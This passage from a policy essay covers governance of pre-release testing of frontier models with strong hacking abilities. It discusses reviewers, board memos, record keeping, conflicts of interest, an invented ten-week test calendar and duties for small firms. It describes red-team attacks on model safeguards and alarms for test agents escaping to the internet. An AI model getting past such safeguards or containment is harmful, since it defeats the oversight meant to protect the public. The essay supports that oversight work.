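If all three reviewers read the same two-page summary and the fault isn't in it, the chance that any of them catches it is close to zero. Using three reviewers also blocks more safe runs. If each wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs, independently, then together they block 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. That seems acceptable for a release that could help someone attack a power grid. A company could give the head of safety, the head of security and the owner of the assessment the right to delay a release by two weeks, and let only the chief executive and the board committee, acting together, override the delay.

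OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and still protect its model better than the competitor does. This is reasonable to an extent, since a safeguard prevents little if attackers can use another model. But two companies could each lower their standards in response to the other. Any decision to lower safeguards should go to the board before it takes effect, with an estimate of the extra harm prepared by someone outside the product team.

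### What the board sees and who keeps the records

Directors won't read a thousand transcripts, so they need a short memo before anyone outside the company gets the model. It should include the test results, a list of what nobody tested, any advice from an agency, and the arguments of anyone who disagreed, in their own words because summaries tend to soften dissent.

OpenAI records the reports that go to its advisory group and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. This is a good habit because an engineer who ran a test can notice if the summary describes it wrongly. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October go further. According to The National Law Review, they cover tamper-resistant logs with timestamps, saved versions of the model and a record of the risk that leaders accepted when they restarted work. Leaders approve the risk assessment beforehand,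 and it may cover several runs.

The people who ran the tests shouldn't be the only ones who hold the records. A compliance or security department can keep them and control who may change or delete them. Classified records have to stay on approved premises, so the unclassified file should include only a note that a classified record exists, who holds it and which decision it affected. Without that note, a new employee might never learn that a classified test took place.

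Keeping everything has disadvantages. Logs may contain users' conversations, which privacy rules may require the company to delete, and they can also be used as evidence in lawsuits. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Contributors to the National Law Review advise companies to settle retention and privacy rules before an incident and to structure investigations, where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects them. If lawyers apply privilege too broadly, they could prevent engineers from reading about earlier failures. A sensible division is to let every safety engineer see what a model did and reserve privilege for legal advice about it.

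### Conflicts of interest

An agency that tests a model may belong to a department that buys it. In 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The following year, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the department could use Claude. A company in that position might hesitate to contest a questionable NSA finding, and an agency eager to use a model might accept its risks more readily. Suspicion of either makes the results less credible, even if it is unfounded.

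The simplest precaution is to have different people handle sales and testing, and to record every conversation in which someone raises both. A company should also assess the government's version of a model separately. Tom's Hardware notes that Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national-security customers, "refuses less" on sensitive requests, which helps intelligence analysts but would also help a spy who stole an analyst's login.

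Outside testers have commercial interests as well. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI, and its researchers' findings might persuade OpenAI to buy more of it. Scale AI, which makes a chemistry test with CAISI, also sells data to AI developers. A company can reduce the problem by paying testers a fixed fee whatever the result, and by barring them from selling fixes for faults they reported for at least a year. The drawback of such a bar is that whoever finds a fault is often the best person to fix it.

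Members of advisory councils tend to have several roles. When Anthropic announced its council, Blunt was on the board of the cyber company Nightwing and Shanahan was on the board of the defence contractor Leidos. Richard Fontaine, another member, runs CNAS, a think tank that publishes research on AI policy. He also belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Anthropic, selects directors for the company's board. Fontaine therefore advises the company on government business and helps choose the directors who oversee the managers pursuing it. Nothing suggests that any of the three has acted improperly. A public register of interests and a rule that members leave discussions that could benefit their other employers would make it easier for them to show that.

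### An invented ten-week calendar

The company, the model and every result in this example are made up. The company sells access to its models online and has two employees with security clearances. Early tests suggest that its new model is very good at hacking. The company plans to give the model to trusted partners first and to the public on the Monday after week 10.

Before testing, the owner writes down what each result would mean, and can use OpenAI's governance framework as a starting point. In the framework's middle tier for hacking, a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

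| Week | Who tests what | Access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner writes threat profiles, and security staff seal off the test network | Company staff only | The heads of research, safety and security must all approve the tests |
| 2 | The red team runs automated hacking tests | Early version, safeguards off | The owner decides whether to order deeper tests |
| 3 | Hired hackers and plant engineers attack copies of utility networks | Same version, on the company's sealed network | The NSA's director finds that the model is covered |
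| 4–5 | CAISI tests hacking and biology, and the NSA runs classified tests | Early version, partly on a classified system | Officials choose their tests, and the company can refuse access |
| 6 | An outside red team attacks the safeguards | Full product, classifier scores, no account bans | The head of safeguards fixes each serious flaw or explains why not |
| 7 | The red team and officials repeat the main tests | Final version, with and without safeguards | The advisory group makes a recommendation |
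| 8 | Partners begin scanning their own systems from Wednesday | Named staff only, with full monitoring | The chief executive, after the board committee has read the memo |
| 9 | Partners report flaws, and investigators look for misuse | Same | The head of safeguards can suspend any account |
| 10 | The red team checks the public version | What a customer would see | The chief executive, unless the board committee objects |

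The government's preview starts on the Monday of week 4 (day 22). If it lasts the full 30 days, partners can have the model on day 52, which gives them 19 days to find and repair flaws before the public release on day 71. A two-week preview would let them start on day 36 and give them 35 days, but they would receive the model before the outside red team had finished testing its safeguards. If the company wants both a full preview and a 60-day head start for partners, it has to delay the public release by about six weeks. The owner should put that choice to the chief executive in week 1, before the marketing department announces a date.

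Suppose the early version broke into the copied utility network in 3 of 20 attempts and the final version in 9 of 20. If the extra training had made no difference, a rise at least this large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The officials tested the weaker version in weeks 4 and 5, so their reassuring results may not apply to the final one. They received the final version on the Monday of week 7, with nine days of the preview left.

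The advisory group recommends delaying partners' access by two weeks, and the head of sales objects that a rival will release first. The chief executive accepts the delay. The order doesn't give officials more than 30 days, but the company can let CAISI continue testing under a separate agreement. If the chief executive had overruled the group, the board committee would have seen the objection and the test results before any partner logged in.

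An assessment schedule needs to leave time for surprises. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI had thought its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and by 1 September 2026 had enough evidence to say that it did. In August, many research projects related to Astra or cyber were on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. A company that had left no time for such a pause would be tempted to dispute the result.

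Tests can also go wrong while they are running. In the invented company, if an alarm indicates that an agent has reached the internet, it goes at once to the on-call engineer, the owner and the head of security. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, the test stops automatically. Engineers will lose some work to false alarms at night, and the owner should make clear that nobody will be blamed for that.

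### A smaller firm without cleared staff

OpenAI has argued that safety obligations should be proportionate to capabilities and risks. Under that principle, if a firm with 60 employees built a hacking model as capable as a large company's, its small size would not reduce its obligations, because the model could do as much damage. OpenAI has also acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules.

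A small firm can still do most of the work. A reasonable minimum would be one full-time owner, an engineer to run tests and an investigator to read flagged conversations, with security testers on contract. The firm could use the headings in METR's published safety and security framework (2025), which has sections on responsibilities, outside assessors, incident response and record keeping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies. It found that they provided for testing models during training and before and after release, and set conditions for halting if safeguards were inadequate. A small firm can adopt both rules at little cost. It can also pay the public to report flaws. Anthropic found that public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, although complex weaknesses tend to need specialists.

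Nobody at the firm needs a clearance to give officials a model. The firm can ask CAISI for an unclassified test and ask whether the NSA considers the model covered. The answer about coverage may be only a sentence long, and CAISI may be too busy to help quickly. The firm could also hire a contractor with cleared staff, but the contractor could not share classified information with the firm and would need the government's permission even to use it in work for a private client.

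Without classified information about what a foreign service can already do, the firm doesn't know how much its model would add. It should therefore assume more uplift than its own tests suggest and limit access accordingly. It can check customers' identities, sell first to security companies it knows, and refuse all detailed questions about nuclear weapon design, although this will frustrate some historians. It should also keep the model's weights private so that it can still switch the model off. If it can't afford to have someone answer alarms at night, it shouldn't leave agents running hacking tests overnight.
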